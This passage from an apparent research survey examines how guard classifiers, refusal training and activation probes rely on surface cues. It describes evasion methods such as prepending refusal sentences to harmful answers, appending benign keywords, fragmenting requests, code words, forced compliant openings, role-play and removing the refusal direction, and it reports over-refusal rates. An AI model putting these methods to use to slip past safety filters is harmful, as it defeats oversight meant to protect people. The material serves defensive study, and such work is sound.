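| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 8.87% | 4.96% | 0.35% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 6.03% | 3.90% | 0.00% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.57% | 5.28% | – |
| Nemotron Reasoning 4B | Aegis2-derived | 4.93% | 3.55% | – |

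The GuardReasoner models still took the shortcut, even though they write out their reasoning before giving a label. Smaller models were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family. Adding the refusal at the end of an answer also worked, hiding 59.39% of harmful answers from WildGuard and 39.09% from the smaller Llama Guard on a second test set. Wang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to judge their refusal-trained models, so they may have missed some successful attacks where the answer mixed a refusal with harmful advice.

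Refusals barely affected the two models trained on Aegis2 data. That data set includes 5,200 added harmless answers that refuse, offer other help, explain the danger or change the subject. These additions make the absence of a refusal a weaker sign of harm, but they don't supply the missing harmful answers that contain refusals. The ranking fits the label counts, although the guard models also differ in size, starting model and training method. A stronger test would retrain WildGuard with a few hundred harmful answers that contain refusals and leave everything else the same.

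The cue is broader than a single word. WildGuard's failure rate was 4.63% when the added text was just "I cannot", 21.35% for a complete refusal and 37.72% for a refusal with an apology. The model seems to detect that a sentence expresses a refusal and give this too much weight. But it doesn't always classify the whole answer as a refusal. In 38% of the cases where a refusal sentence made it miss the harm, its separate label for whether the answer refuses or complies did not switch to "refusing".

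### Switching off the parts that carry the shortcut

To repair the models without retraining them, Feng and colleagues looked for the internal components responsible for the mistaken verdicts. For each model, they collected up to 300 cases in which an added refusal had caused it to miss a harmful answer, along with ordinary refusals and helpful answers. They then learned an on-off switch for each attention head and neuron. One group of components had to reproduce the model's normal verdicts and the other its mistaken ones, with a penalty to keep the second group small. They permanently switched off the second group, which contained between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components.

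Across the seven models, the average failure rate fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. The average for refusals at the end of an answer also fell, from 12.17% to 2.82%, even though the researchers had used only refusals at the start. The models could still recognise real refusals almost as well as before.

Some of the improvement may come from flagging more answers in general. After the repair, the smaller Llama Guard caught 77.30% of unmodified harmful answers, up from 64.18%, but the share of its flagged answers that were really harmful fell from about 70% to 56%, as calculated from the reported scores. A model that flags more answers overall is less likely to reverse a harmful verdict, whether or not it still relies on the refusal. Testing the control sentences again after the repair would have helped to separate these effects.

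### Keywords in prompts

Guard models that screen prompts can pick up cues as well. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for words tied to the labels in WildGuard's training prompts. They scored each word w for a label y by

p(w, y) × log[p(y | w) / p(y)],

which is high for words that are both common and closely tied to the label. Suppose half of all prompts are harmless, and "how" appears in 20% of prompts, nine tenths of them harmless. Its score is 0.18 × ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.11. If "gnome" appears in one prompt in a thousand, always a harmless one, it scores only 0.0007.

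The five items most strongly tied to harmless prompts were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". The harmless training prompts were mostly questions and the harmful ones mostly commands, such as "Write" or "Create". A blunt question was a cue for safety in this data set, though it might be a cue for harm in another.

Guard models missed more harmful prompts when researchers appended words tied to harmless ones. Out of 683 harmful prompts, NemoGuard missed 135 with up to 100 such words appended, compared with about 40 without them, and WildGuard missed 20, compared with about five. Both models also rejected random lists of words more often when the lists contained more words tied to harmful prompts. Such lists are unlike anything a user would send, so this test shows that keywords have some influence but not how often they determine the verdict on a normal prompt.

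To see how the cues affect ordinary performance, Tasawong and colleagues compared six existing benchmarks that contain different mixes of words, without editing the prompts. The table gives the average share of words in harmless prompts that came from each keyword list, and WildGuard's precision (the share of flagged prompts that were harmful).

| Prompts | Words tied to harmless prompts | Words tied to harmful prompts | Precision |
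|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's training set | 33.0% | 16.5% | – |
| XSTest | 29.4% | 13.2% | 98.4% |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5% | 27.6% | 92.6% |
| OR-Bench | 14.6% | 29.8% | 39.9% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 23.8% | 57.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 7.3% | 26.3% | 58.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 31.2% | 68.8% |

Precision was highest where the wording most resembled the training data, as the researchers expected. The rest of the table doesn't follow this pattern, since JailbreakBench differs most from the training data but has higher precision than three of the other sets. Precision also depends on how many harmful prompts a set contains and how borderline its harmless ones are, and the OR-Bench prompts were a subset chosen for being hard.

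WildGuard's results on the harmful prompts in XSTest are evidence against a strong keyword shortcut. On average, 36.2% of the words in these prompts came from the harmless list and 13.5% from the harmful one, the reverse of the pattern in the training set's harmful prompts. WildGuard still caught 91.5% of the harmful XSTest prompts. It caught 99% of the harmful JailbreakBench requests, which use the expected words, but also flagged about 45 of the 100 harmless ones. Unfamiliar wording therefore seems to have caused many more false alarms than missed attacks, although the benchmarks differ in more than their keywords.

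Tasawong and colleagues then tried to remove the effect of keywords. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps the keywords, and subtracted a share of the guard model's output on the shuffled version from its output on the original. At full strength, the correction for harmful keywords raised WildGuard's average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered the share of harmful prompts it caught from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for harmless keywords had the opposite effects.

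That looks much like adjusting the threshold for flagging a prompt. The shuffled prompts still contain words such as "steal", so the correction also removes real evidence of intent. The researchers conclude that developers need to deal with the problem in training.

### Prompt injection

Applications often give a language model outside text, such as a web page or an email, along with the developer's instructions. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into that text, or types them directly, to make the model follow them instead of the developer's.

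Developers train models to resist such attacks, mostly with examples that put a harmless task first and the attack later, often with a phrase about ignoring earlier instructions. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested whether this training teaches models to reject harmless text because of its position, words or topic. They studied two training methods, StruQ and SecAlign, on Llama 3 and Mistral models, as well as five separate prompt filters.

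To test the effect of position, they put two unrelated exam questions into one prompt and recorded how often the model refused each. The table gives refusal rates on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | MMLU, first question | MMLU, second question | GPQA, first question | GPQA, second question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.5% | 4.0% | 0% | 8% |
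| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 14% | 66% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 4% | 50% |
| Mistral | 2.7% | 2.3% | 24% | 16% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 14% | 34% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 6% | 74% |

Neither question was harmful, and the untrained models refused few second questions on MMLU, so the training created the difference. Whether refusing the second question is a mistake depends on the prompt's format. StruQ divides a prompt into an instruction field and a data field, and trains the model to prioritize the instruction field. A model that ignored a second question in the data field would be doing what its developers wanted, but ignoring it would be an error if both questions were in the instruction field.

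To test the effect of wording, the researchers used 113 harmless prompts containing expressions common in attacks. In the most informative comparison, they removed those expressions and ran the separate filters again.

| Filter | Harmless prompts rejected, with the expressions | Harmless prompts rejected, without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
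| PromptGuard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The trigger words account for most of PromptGuard 2's errors and more than half of ProtectAI's, but almost none of those made by Deepset's filter, which rejected nearly everything. The paper's headline claim that one trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50% comes from another comparison, in which Lakera Guard rejected 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of harmless prompts containing the trigger expressions. The two sets contained different prompts, and removing the expressions lowered Lakera Guard's rejection rate by only about 11 points. The effect on the trained chat models was smaller and less consistent. With SecAlign, Llama 3 refused ten more of the 113 prompts than before, while Mistral refused three fewer.

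The evidence about topics is the weakest. Li and colleagues report that average accuracy on three sets of exam questions fell from 31.6% to 12.8% for Llama 3 with StruQ and from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral with SecAlign. They attribute this to subjects missing from the defence data, but they didn't compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones. Three of the four averages for the defended models match the averages from the two-question test, so refusals of second questions must account for much of the drop. On first questions alone, Llama 3's accuracy on MMLU fell from 68% to 60% with StruQ and 55% with SecAlign, which could be a general loss of ability.

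### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's filters show how much varied training data can achieve. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers, that block help with weapons of mass destruction. Their training data come from a "constitution", a written list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content.

1. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category on the list, with harmful and harmless answers.
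2. Another model removes accidental refusals.
3. The developers create more versions by translating and paraphrasing the text, changing the system prompt and applying known jailbreaks, alone or in combination.
4. They add a pool of ordinary harmless conversations.

The permitted categories for the chemical-weapons filter include everyday chemistry, harmless requests on other subjects, and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry. The last group keeps the classifier from treating every harmful-sounding request as a chemical threat. In an earlier version, the developers also varied both harmful and harmless examples through changes such as translation and role-play, which made those features less predictive of the label.

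When Sharma and colleagues left out the harmless examples generated from the constitution but kept the ordinary conversations, the share of attacks caught fell by over 40%, at thresholds calibrated to limit false alarms. Ordinary conversations alone gave the classifier too little information to separate harmful content from harmless content. Using more kinds of rewording also generally improved detection.

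The main automated test used 5,681 attacks built from techniques absent from the rewordings used in training. The attacks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 86% of the time without the filters and less than 5% of the time with them. This is much better evidence than a test on familiar attacks, but every prompt targeted one of ten questions about chemical weapons. The researchers also used their jailbreak collection to set the filters' thresholds, which may have slightly improved the results.

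The filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's own chatbot traffic. The increase was larger for harmless conversations close to the forbidden subject, with an extra 3.4% blocked in a sample about chemistry. The filters also wrongly flagged 26.05% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, compared with 1.50% of those in MMLU. Larger classifiers made fewer such errors at the same level of protection, so the errors may have come from the filters' limited ability to interpret advanced chemistry.

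The developers deliberately trained the prompt filter to block any attempt to teach the chatbot a cipher, even for a harmless message. This blocks some innocent uses in order to stop a whole class of attacks. Relying on this cue would count as a shortcut in a two-by-two test.

About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to jailbreak an earlier prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that worked on nearly all the target questions, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Many of the partly successful attacks paraphrased a question until it sounded innocent. Sharma and colleagues believe that the answers these attacks produced often contained less useful information than their scores suggested.

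*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two later attacks that got past the filters. Attackers split a request into fragments spread through a longer text, or had the chatbot answer in code words that meant nothing without the prompt. The answer filter never saw the prompt, so the second failure came more from missing information than from a shortcut. The new version reads each answer together with its prompt. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. The new rate is about half the old one, but the counts are small.

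The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In over 1,700 hours of attacks, no method got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, but this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

The first stage of that system is a linear probe, which estimates harm from a learned weighted sum of the chatbot's internal activations. Other probes of this kind have relied heavily on wording. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that their AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when lexical cues were removed. AUROC is the chance that a harmful prompt ranks above a harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and a score below 0.10 means the ranking was almost reversed. Anthropic's system doesn't depend on the probe alone, because it sends suspicious exchanges to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate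 classifier.

### From filters to chat models

Most of these guard models are language models fine-tuned on labelled examples, much as developers fine-tune chatbots to refuse. The refusal-cue experiment therefore shows that such training can teach a model a shortcut even when every label is correct, and that counting the examples can show developers where to look for it. They could make the same count for refusal training if they also labelled each request's framing and style.

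The size of the effect doesn't carry over to chatbots, because the most vulnerable guard models were small and a chatbot's training data may contain hundreds of other signals that compete with any one cue. The particular cue doesn't carry over either, because a guard model reads a finished answer, while a chatbot decides whether to refuse before or while writing one.

A filter also has a single objective, while a chatbot has competing ones. Anthropic built its filters from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet they blocked most of the disguised requests that Sonnet had answered. A language model could therefore still detect the harm despite the disguises. Sonnet may have missed it, or detected it and answered anyway. The filters also had the advantage of training on many disguises, and the answer filter had access to the harmful text itself.

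Sharma and colleagues also tried the more direct approach of fine-tuning chat models on successful attacks. In preliminary experiments, the improvement did not reliably carry over to other settings, such as from ordinary text to code. They also found that classifiers worked better when they started from a pretrained model than from a safety-trained one. They suspect that safety training had made the model's associations too broad, so that it treated every discussion of explosives as harmful, for example, and that training on the new labels then had to undo this.

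## What models represent about harm and about refusal

When a chatbot answers a disguised harmful request, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet often did without its filters, the changed wording may have kept it from detecting the harm. Or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway, which would mean its refusals depend on something other than detecting harm. The answers look the same either way, so researchers have looked for the difference in the activations of open-weight models.

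### Directions in activation space

Researchers can treat a token's activations at a given layer, usually several thousand numbers, as a point in space. To find a direction for harm, they average the activations for many harmful requests and subtract the average for many harmless ones.

With two numbers instead of thousands, suppose the harmful average is (4, 3) and the harmless average is (1, −1). The direction r is then (3, 4), which has length 5. A new request with activations h = (5, 5) has a score along r of

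(5 × 3 + 5 × 4) / 5 = 7.

The harmful average scores 4.8 on this scale and the harmless average −0.2, so the new request looks harmful. But the two sets of requests may also differ in length or bluntness, and r would reflect those differences too.

To find out what the direction does, researchers change the activations and see how the model's behaviour changes. Adding r to the harmless average gives (4, 3), the harmful average. Removing r from the new request gives

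h − (h·r / ‖r‖²) r = (5, 5) − 1.4 × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6),

which scores zero along r.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues found that removing one direction stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Later studies found that several directions contribute to refusal. But attack success still rose sharply when Coalson and Hong removed a single direction from four models in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026).

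Researchers computed this refusal direction from harmful requests, which the model refused, and harmless requests, which it answered. The direction could therefore represent either harm or refusal, though researchers often took it to represent harm.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. They used chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat-template markers that follow it, just before the answer begins.

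At each position, they compared a request's activations with the averages for two groups that the model had handled correctly:

s = cos(h, refused harmful average) − cos(h, answered harmless average).

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so a positive s means the request is closer to the refused harmful ones. At the end of the request, s was mostly positive for harmful requests that the model answered and negative for harmless ones that it refused. After the markers, the signs reversed. The activations therefore seemed to reflect harmfulness at the first position and whether the model would refuse at the second.

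The choice of data could explain part of the result at the first position. The harmless requests that the models refused came from XSTest, and the researchers had included other XSTest questions in the harmless average. The refused requests may have scored as harmless partly because their style resembled that of those questions.

Zhao and colleagues' causal test is less open to this objection. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Because "No" is also a typical refusal word, a stronger harm signal should make the model more likely to answer "Certainly", while a stronger refusal signal should make it more likely to answer "No".

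On Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", and subtracting it from harmful requests changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". Adding the refusal direction to harmless requests generally left the answer at "No", and subtracting it from harmful requests did not produce "No". The other models gave similar results. Adding the harmfulness direction to ordinary harmless requests also made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, so the direction's effect can't just be to make a model say yes.

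The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to the whole prompt because it had almost no effect otherwise. They also had to reword the question for some models, which sometimes ignored it. Still, the opposite effects would be hard to explain if both directions carried the same information. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) uses the same test to distinguish attention heads involved in recognising harm from those involved in refusing.

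The harm signal also varied by subject. For requests about hate, harassment and violence, subtracting a harmfulness direction computed from that category made Qwen2 reply "No" every time, while subtracting one computed from political campaigning did so only 32% of the time. The refusal directions were much more similar across categories, which suggests that the model has a fairly general signal for refusing and more specific ones for kinds of harm.

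### What different jailbreaks do to the two signals

Zhao and colleagues turned the harm signal into a detector called Latent Guard. It averages s over all layers at the end of the request and flags the request if the average is positive. It needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 on successful jailbreaks and on the models' other mistakes. The table gives the share of prompts each detector classified correctly, with Latent Guard first.

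| Prompts | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with an optimised suffix | 100.0% / 100.0% | 91.0% / 99.2% | 100.0% / 97.8% |
| Harmful, in a jailbreak template | 100.0% / 76.0% | 100.0% / 50.0% | 53.5% / 91.4% |
| Harmful, reworded persuasively | 41.6% / 0.0% | 65.0% / 6.8% | 75.0% / 17.8% |
| Harmful and plain, but answered | 93.9% / 45.5% | 59.3% / 37.3% | 54.6% / 59.4% |
| Harmless, but refused | 100.0% / 84.4% | 78.5% / 50.0% | 91.6% / 50.0% |

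If the detector measures harmfulness correctly, the models represented nearly all the requests with suffixes as harmful and answered them anyway. They more often failed to represent the harm when requests used persuasion, in 58% of cases on Llama 2 and 25% on Qwen2. Qwen2 also seems to have failed to represent the harm in almost half of the template attacks.

The 100% scores on templates are less convincing because Zhao and colleagues didn't test harmless requests in the same templates. A detector that flagged every role-play would also score 100%.

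*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then put both into the same role-play. For example, it might pair a request for a plan to steal a gnome with one for a plan to buy a gnome. Because the role-play is the same for both requests, it can't explain any difference that remains between them.

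They measured how much of the original difference remained. Let r be the average difference between the plain harmful and harmless requests, and let δ be the difference after adding the role-play. The share that remains is

ρ = δ·r / ‖r‖².

If r is (3, 4) and the role-play shrinks the difference to (0.6, 0.8), then ρ is (1.8 + 3.2)/25, or 0.2. In three model families, when role-play turned refusals into answers, ρ stayed high over the words of the request but fell at the markers just before the answer. Adding back the lost difference at those markers made the models refuse again, so its loss there helped cause the answers.

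The high ρ over the request could reflect the difference between the words "steal" and "buy" rather than recognised harm. A model must represent that difference even if it makes no judgement about it. Zhao and colleagues' question about harm provides better evidence of a judgement, but they asked it about plain requests instead of role-plays.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that the effect depends on the attack. In a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a persona template suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. The harm signal was low for requests rewritten by PAIR, and both signals were low for requests disguised as code. Personas and suffixes leave the harmful request in the prompt, whereas PAIR and persuasion rewrite it. A low harm signal after rewriting may be correct if the new version asks for something milder.

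The successful PAIR prompts activated the refusal direction, yet the model answered them. Strong activation along that direction is therefore not always enough to produce a refusal.

### Whether the harm signal decays

*From Shallow to Deep* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the finding that models often detect harm and answer anyway. It argues that a model stops detecting harmful intent when an attacker forces its answer to start with a compliant phrase. Anyone running an open-weight model can do this by writing the first words of the reply.

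Zhou and colleagues trained a linear probe on Llama 2's final-layer activations for 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. The probe was over 98% accurate at the end of the request. After the forced opening, its accuracy fell to 50% according to the paper's text, or slightly more according to a figure caption. The researchers call this "semantic representation decay".

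The next table compares the settings of the four studies.

| Study | Models | Attacks | Where they read the harm signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2 | Suffixes, templates, persuasion | End of the request, average of all layers | Often remains, less so under persuasion |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Three model families | Role-play | The request and the markers before the answer | Strong at the request, weaker before the answer |
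| Zhou and colleagues | Llama 2 | Forced opening | Inside the answer, final layer | Falls to about chance |
| Chua and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 | Persona, PAIR, code | The request and the answer, late layers | Depends on the attack, then returns during the answer |

The studies mostly don't conflict, because they read the signal at different positions. These models process text from left to right, so later words can't change the activations of earlier ones. A forced opening would therefore not change the activations that Zhao and colleagues read at the end of the request, and the model could still use them through attention. Zhou and colleagues' result means that their probe no longer finds the signal at later positions.

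The signal could still be there in another form. A probe trained on activations at the end of a request may not work a few words into an answer, where harm could be represented differently. An accuracy of 50% could also mean that the probe classified all 200 requests as harmless, perhaps because the forced opening shifted every score in the same direction. The two groups merge in Zhou and colleagues' plots, which suggests more than a shift, but the plots show only two dimensions. Training a new probe at the later positions would show whether the signal is still there.

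Chua and colleagues computed new directions from the first 32 tokens of answers and found that the harm signal returned as the model wrote, even when it had been low at the prompt. This is evidence against a general loss of the signal, but by then the answer contains harmful text, so the signal may reflect what the model has just written instead of what the user asked for. They also plotted each attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the recovery look as strong as possible.

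A small experiment in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) shows that a forced opening can stop refusal even after a model has represented a request's intent as harmful. The experiment used 24 requests that could be innocent or harmful, such as how to get into a locked phone. A 1.5-billion-parameter model refused 15 of them, and its activations for those 15 indicated harmful intent on average. With a forced opening, it refused none.

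Zhou and colleagues also trained models to stop partway through a harmful answer by penalising each token that continued it. On Llama 2, the success rate of forced openings fell from 27.1% to 0%, and PAIR's fell from 24.2% to 12.5%. The training included forced openings and half-written harmful answers, so the fall to 0% was measured on a type of attack the model had already seen. Their tests of the models' other abilities covered maths, coding and truthfulness but not over-refusal.

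### Refusal that depends on one mechanism

If models often represent requests as harmful without refusing them, the weakness may be in how refusal works. Coalson and Hong call current refusal "fail-open", like a lock that opens when it loses power. All six jailbreaks they tried weakened the main refusal direction, in one case by 83%. The models' other refusal-related directions did not make up for the loss.

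Their remedy trains a model to refuse in several independent ways:

1. They find a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing.
2. They remove it, along with every direction found earlier, whenever the model processes a harmful request.
3. They train the model to refuse under these conditions, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.
4. They repeat the process up to ten times.

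Removing all ten directions from a version of Llama 3 trained this way raised attack success only from 0% to 1%. When training blocked just the latest direction each time, removing all ten raised it to 97%. Blocking the earlier directions as well therefore produced backups that worked.

Across five models and six jailbreaks, average attack success was 1.6%. The best competing method, latent adversarial training, averaged 2.1%, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Coalson and Hong report little extra over-refusal, but averages calculated from their results show that the refusal rate on 50 harmless XSTest questions rose from 7.6% to 20.4%. Llama 2 accounted for much of the increase, and Qwen 2.5 refused slightly fewer questions than before.

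Backups for refusal don't necessarily correct a shortcut. If all of them respond to the word "steal", a request that avoids the word will get past them, and a harmless question that contains it may trigger them. The results on PAIR suggest that the models don't rely only on particular words, since PAIR rewrites requests and still succeeded at most 4% of the time. But the experiments don't include harmless requests in the same disguises, so the models may also have become more likely to refuse disguised requests in general.

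### Detectors that learn cues

Everything above relies on reading harm correctly from activations, but a probe can learn a shortcut just as a model can. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the final-layer activations of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the data sets used in training, but they missed most harmful requests from other data sets. For Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on one set of harmful requests caught 41.7% of those in AdvBench and 29.0% of those in HarmBench.

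The researchers tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its structure. For example, "How do I steal a gnome?" might become "How do I paint a gnome?" GPT-4o then paraphrased these harmless versions to change their structure as well. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca.

| Model | Original harmful requests | Harmless versions, same structure | Harmless versions, new structure |
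|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The Llama probe flagged 79.4% of the harmless versions when they kept the structure of AdvBench requests but only 4.0% after paraphrasing, so it had evidently learned the structure. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless questions, so they depended on alarming words too. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data.

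These failures show only that the probes could separate the two training sets without a representation of harm. The models may still have one. When the researchers asked the same models whether requests were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes don't use this understanding. However, they asked only about the original AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly prompts, which word counts can also separate fairly well. Asking about the harmless versions would have been a much better test.

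Latent Guard also performs poorly on unfamiliar data. Using Qwen2's activations, it caught only 21.5% of the sexual content in OpenAI's moderation set. After Zhao and colleagues added 50 examples from that category, it caught 94.1%, but they don't report how many harmless texts it then flagged. The version based on Llama 2 let through only 35.3% of the safe prompts in ToxicChat. Its high scores on jailbreaks may therefore come partly from a tendency to flag anything unfamiliar.

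More varied training data seem to help. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested probes on 13 data sets of jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary chat, leaving each one out of training in turn. They also appended an instruction asking the model to classify the input, and read the activations after it. Adding the instruction raised the average AUROC on unseen data by up to about four percentage points, and raised Llama's score on harmful requests from HarmBench from 81% to 91%.

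The labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so asking for a classification mattered more than mentioning harm. This makes it less likely that the probes were just detecting alarming words in the instruction. But a probe with a high AUROC can still misclassify many prompts at a fixed threshold, and David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect actual harmfulness.

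### What the model knows and what triggers refusal

Safety-trained models learn more than the wording of harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues changed a model's classification of requests as harmful separately from its tendency to refuse, which would not be possible if it had only learned to associate certain wording with refusal. When they fine-tuned a model on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, it began to answer new harmful requests, but its internal signal for harm barely changed.

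A weaker claim about knowledge still holds, because persuasion, PAIR and code attacks can lower the harm signal. Against these attacks, strengthening the link between harm and refusal at the end of the prompt would not be enough, so Chua and colleagues trained models to link the harm and refusal signals in both the prompt and the answer. This cut average attack success to between a fifth and a quarter of its original level.

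The claim that misleading cues trigger refusal has better support, especially from harmless requests. Llama 3 refused to explain how to "strangle options" to make money. Of the harmless requests it refused, Latent Guard classified 78.5% as harmless. If those classifications are right, something other than a representation of harm caused those refusals, and the alarming words in XSTest's requests are the obvious candidate. Competing objectives can't explain these mistakes, because the instruction to help and the harmlessness of the request both favour answering.

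When a model answers a harmful request framed as role-play, its activations may fit two explanations equally well. The model might represent the harm but answer because its refusals depend on plain wording, or because the instruction to stay in character outweighs its tendency to refuse. Either would produce a strong harm signal at the request and a weak refusal signal before the answer. Researchers could learn more by comparing both signals in two copies of a model, one trained on plain wording and one on varied wording. If both copies represented harm equally well but only the plain-wording copy failed to refuse requests disguised in new ways, the reliance on wording would lie in the link between harm and refusal.

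## Training models to answer the same request alike in any wording

If a model refuses harmful requests because of their wording, a developer can reword those requests and train the model to respond as it did to the plain versions. Testing the model on unfamiliar attacks helps show whether this training removes the reliance on wording or only teaches the model to refuse more wordings. The result therefore depends on which attacks a study counts as unfamiliar.

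Many studies hold back some harmful requests during training and then test them in the same kind of disguise. A stricter test holds back a whole family of attacks. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, sort 34 attack methods into seven types:

- searches guided by the model's probabilities or gradients
- small scrambles of the text
- prompts written by another language model
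- conversations that build up over several turns
- weaknesses such as ciphers and rare languages
- strategies designed by people, such as persuasion
- mutated templates

These types classify prompts by how an attacker produces them, not by the cues they contain. PAIR belongs to the third type and DAN, a well-known persona prompt, belongs to the sixth, but both often involve role-play. A model trained on one and tested on the other may therefore have seen the relevant cue before.

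### Harmful and harmless requests in the same disguise

*WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a training data set that contains harmful and harmless requests in both plain and jailbreak-like form. These are the same four groups as in the two-by-two test. For example, a harmful role-play might have a retired burglar explain how to steal a garden gnome, while its harmless counterpart might have him explain how to light a garden to deter thieves.

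Each group rules out a different shortcut. If the developer leaves out a group, some rule will fit all the remaining examples and still be wrong on the missing ones.

| Group left out | A rule that fits the other three | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, disguised | Refuse only plain harmful requests | Answers jailbreaks |
| Harmless, disguised | Refuse plain harmful requests and everything in a disguise | Refuses innocent role-plays |
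| Harmful, plain | Refuse only disguised harmful requests | Answers blunt harmful requests |
| Harmless, plain | Refuse disguised harmful requests and everything plain | Refuses ordinary questions |

A chat model has usually learned to handle plainly worded requests already, so the disguised requests, both harmful and harmless, matter most. Developers who collect successful jailbreaks and pair them with refusals cover the harmful disguised requests but not the harmless ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's fix for past-tense jailbreaks had this gap, because they added ordinary conversations instead of matched harmless questions about the past.

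The proportion of harmless examples matters too. If harmless role-plays were rare, a model that refused every role-play would still fit most of the data. Even a balanced training set doesn't determine how the model will treat disguises missing from it, such as verse.

### Copying the response to the plain request

To build contrastive data, someone must decide which requests are harmful and what the right answers are. Consistency training instead uses the model's own answers as targets. It pairs a plain request x with a disguised version x̃ and trains the model to respond to x̃ as it already responds to x. For example, if the model refuses a harmful question asked plainly, it learns to refuse the same question in a role-play.

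In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the developer records the model's answer to a plain request x and fine-tunes the model to give the same answer to a disguised version, x̃. Irpan, Turner and colleagues applied this to jailbreaks in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). They also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which trains the model so that its activations for x̃ match those for x wherever the two prompts share text. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* reports that ACT did not consistently improve on BCT. ACT also needs the plain request's words to appear in the disguised prompt, which limits its use against attacks such as PAIR that rewrite the request.

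The on-policy version replaces the recorded answers. The model being trained, π_θ, writes its own answer y to the disguised prompt. A frozen copy of the original model, π_T, then scores the same answer as if it were a reply to the plain request. For each token, training uses the difference

δₜ = ln π_θ(yₜ | earlier tokens, x̃) − ln π_T(yₜ | earlier tokens, x).

Suppose the model would begin its reply to the role-play with "Sure" 80% of the time and "Sorry" 20% of the time, while the frozen copy, which sees only the plain request, gives these words probabilities of 1% and 99%. If the model writes "Sure", δ is ln(0.80/0.01), or about 4.4. If it writes "Sorry", δ is ln(0.20/0.99), or about −1.6. The average is

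0.8 × 4.4 − 0.2 × 1.6 ≈ 3.2.

This average is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the frozen copy's. It is zero when the two agree, and training lowers it by making "Sure" less likely and "Sorry" more likely. Because the model keeps writing new answers as it changes, training corrects the model's current mistakes instead of teaching it one fixed text.

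### A stronger attacker from a familiar family

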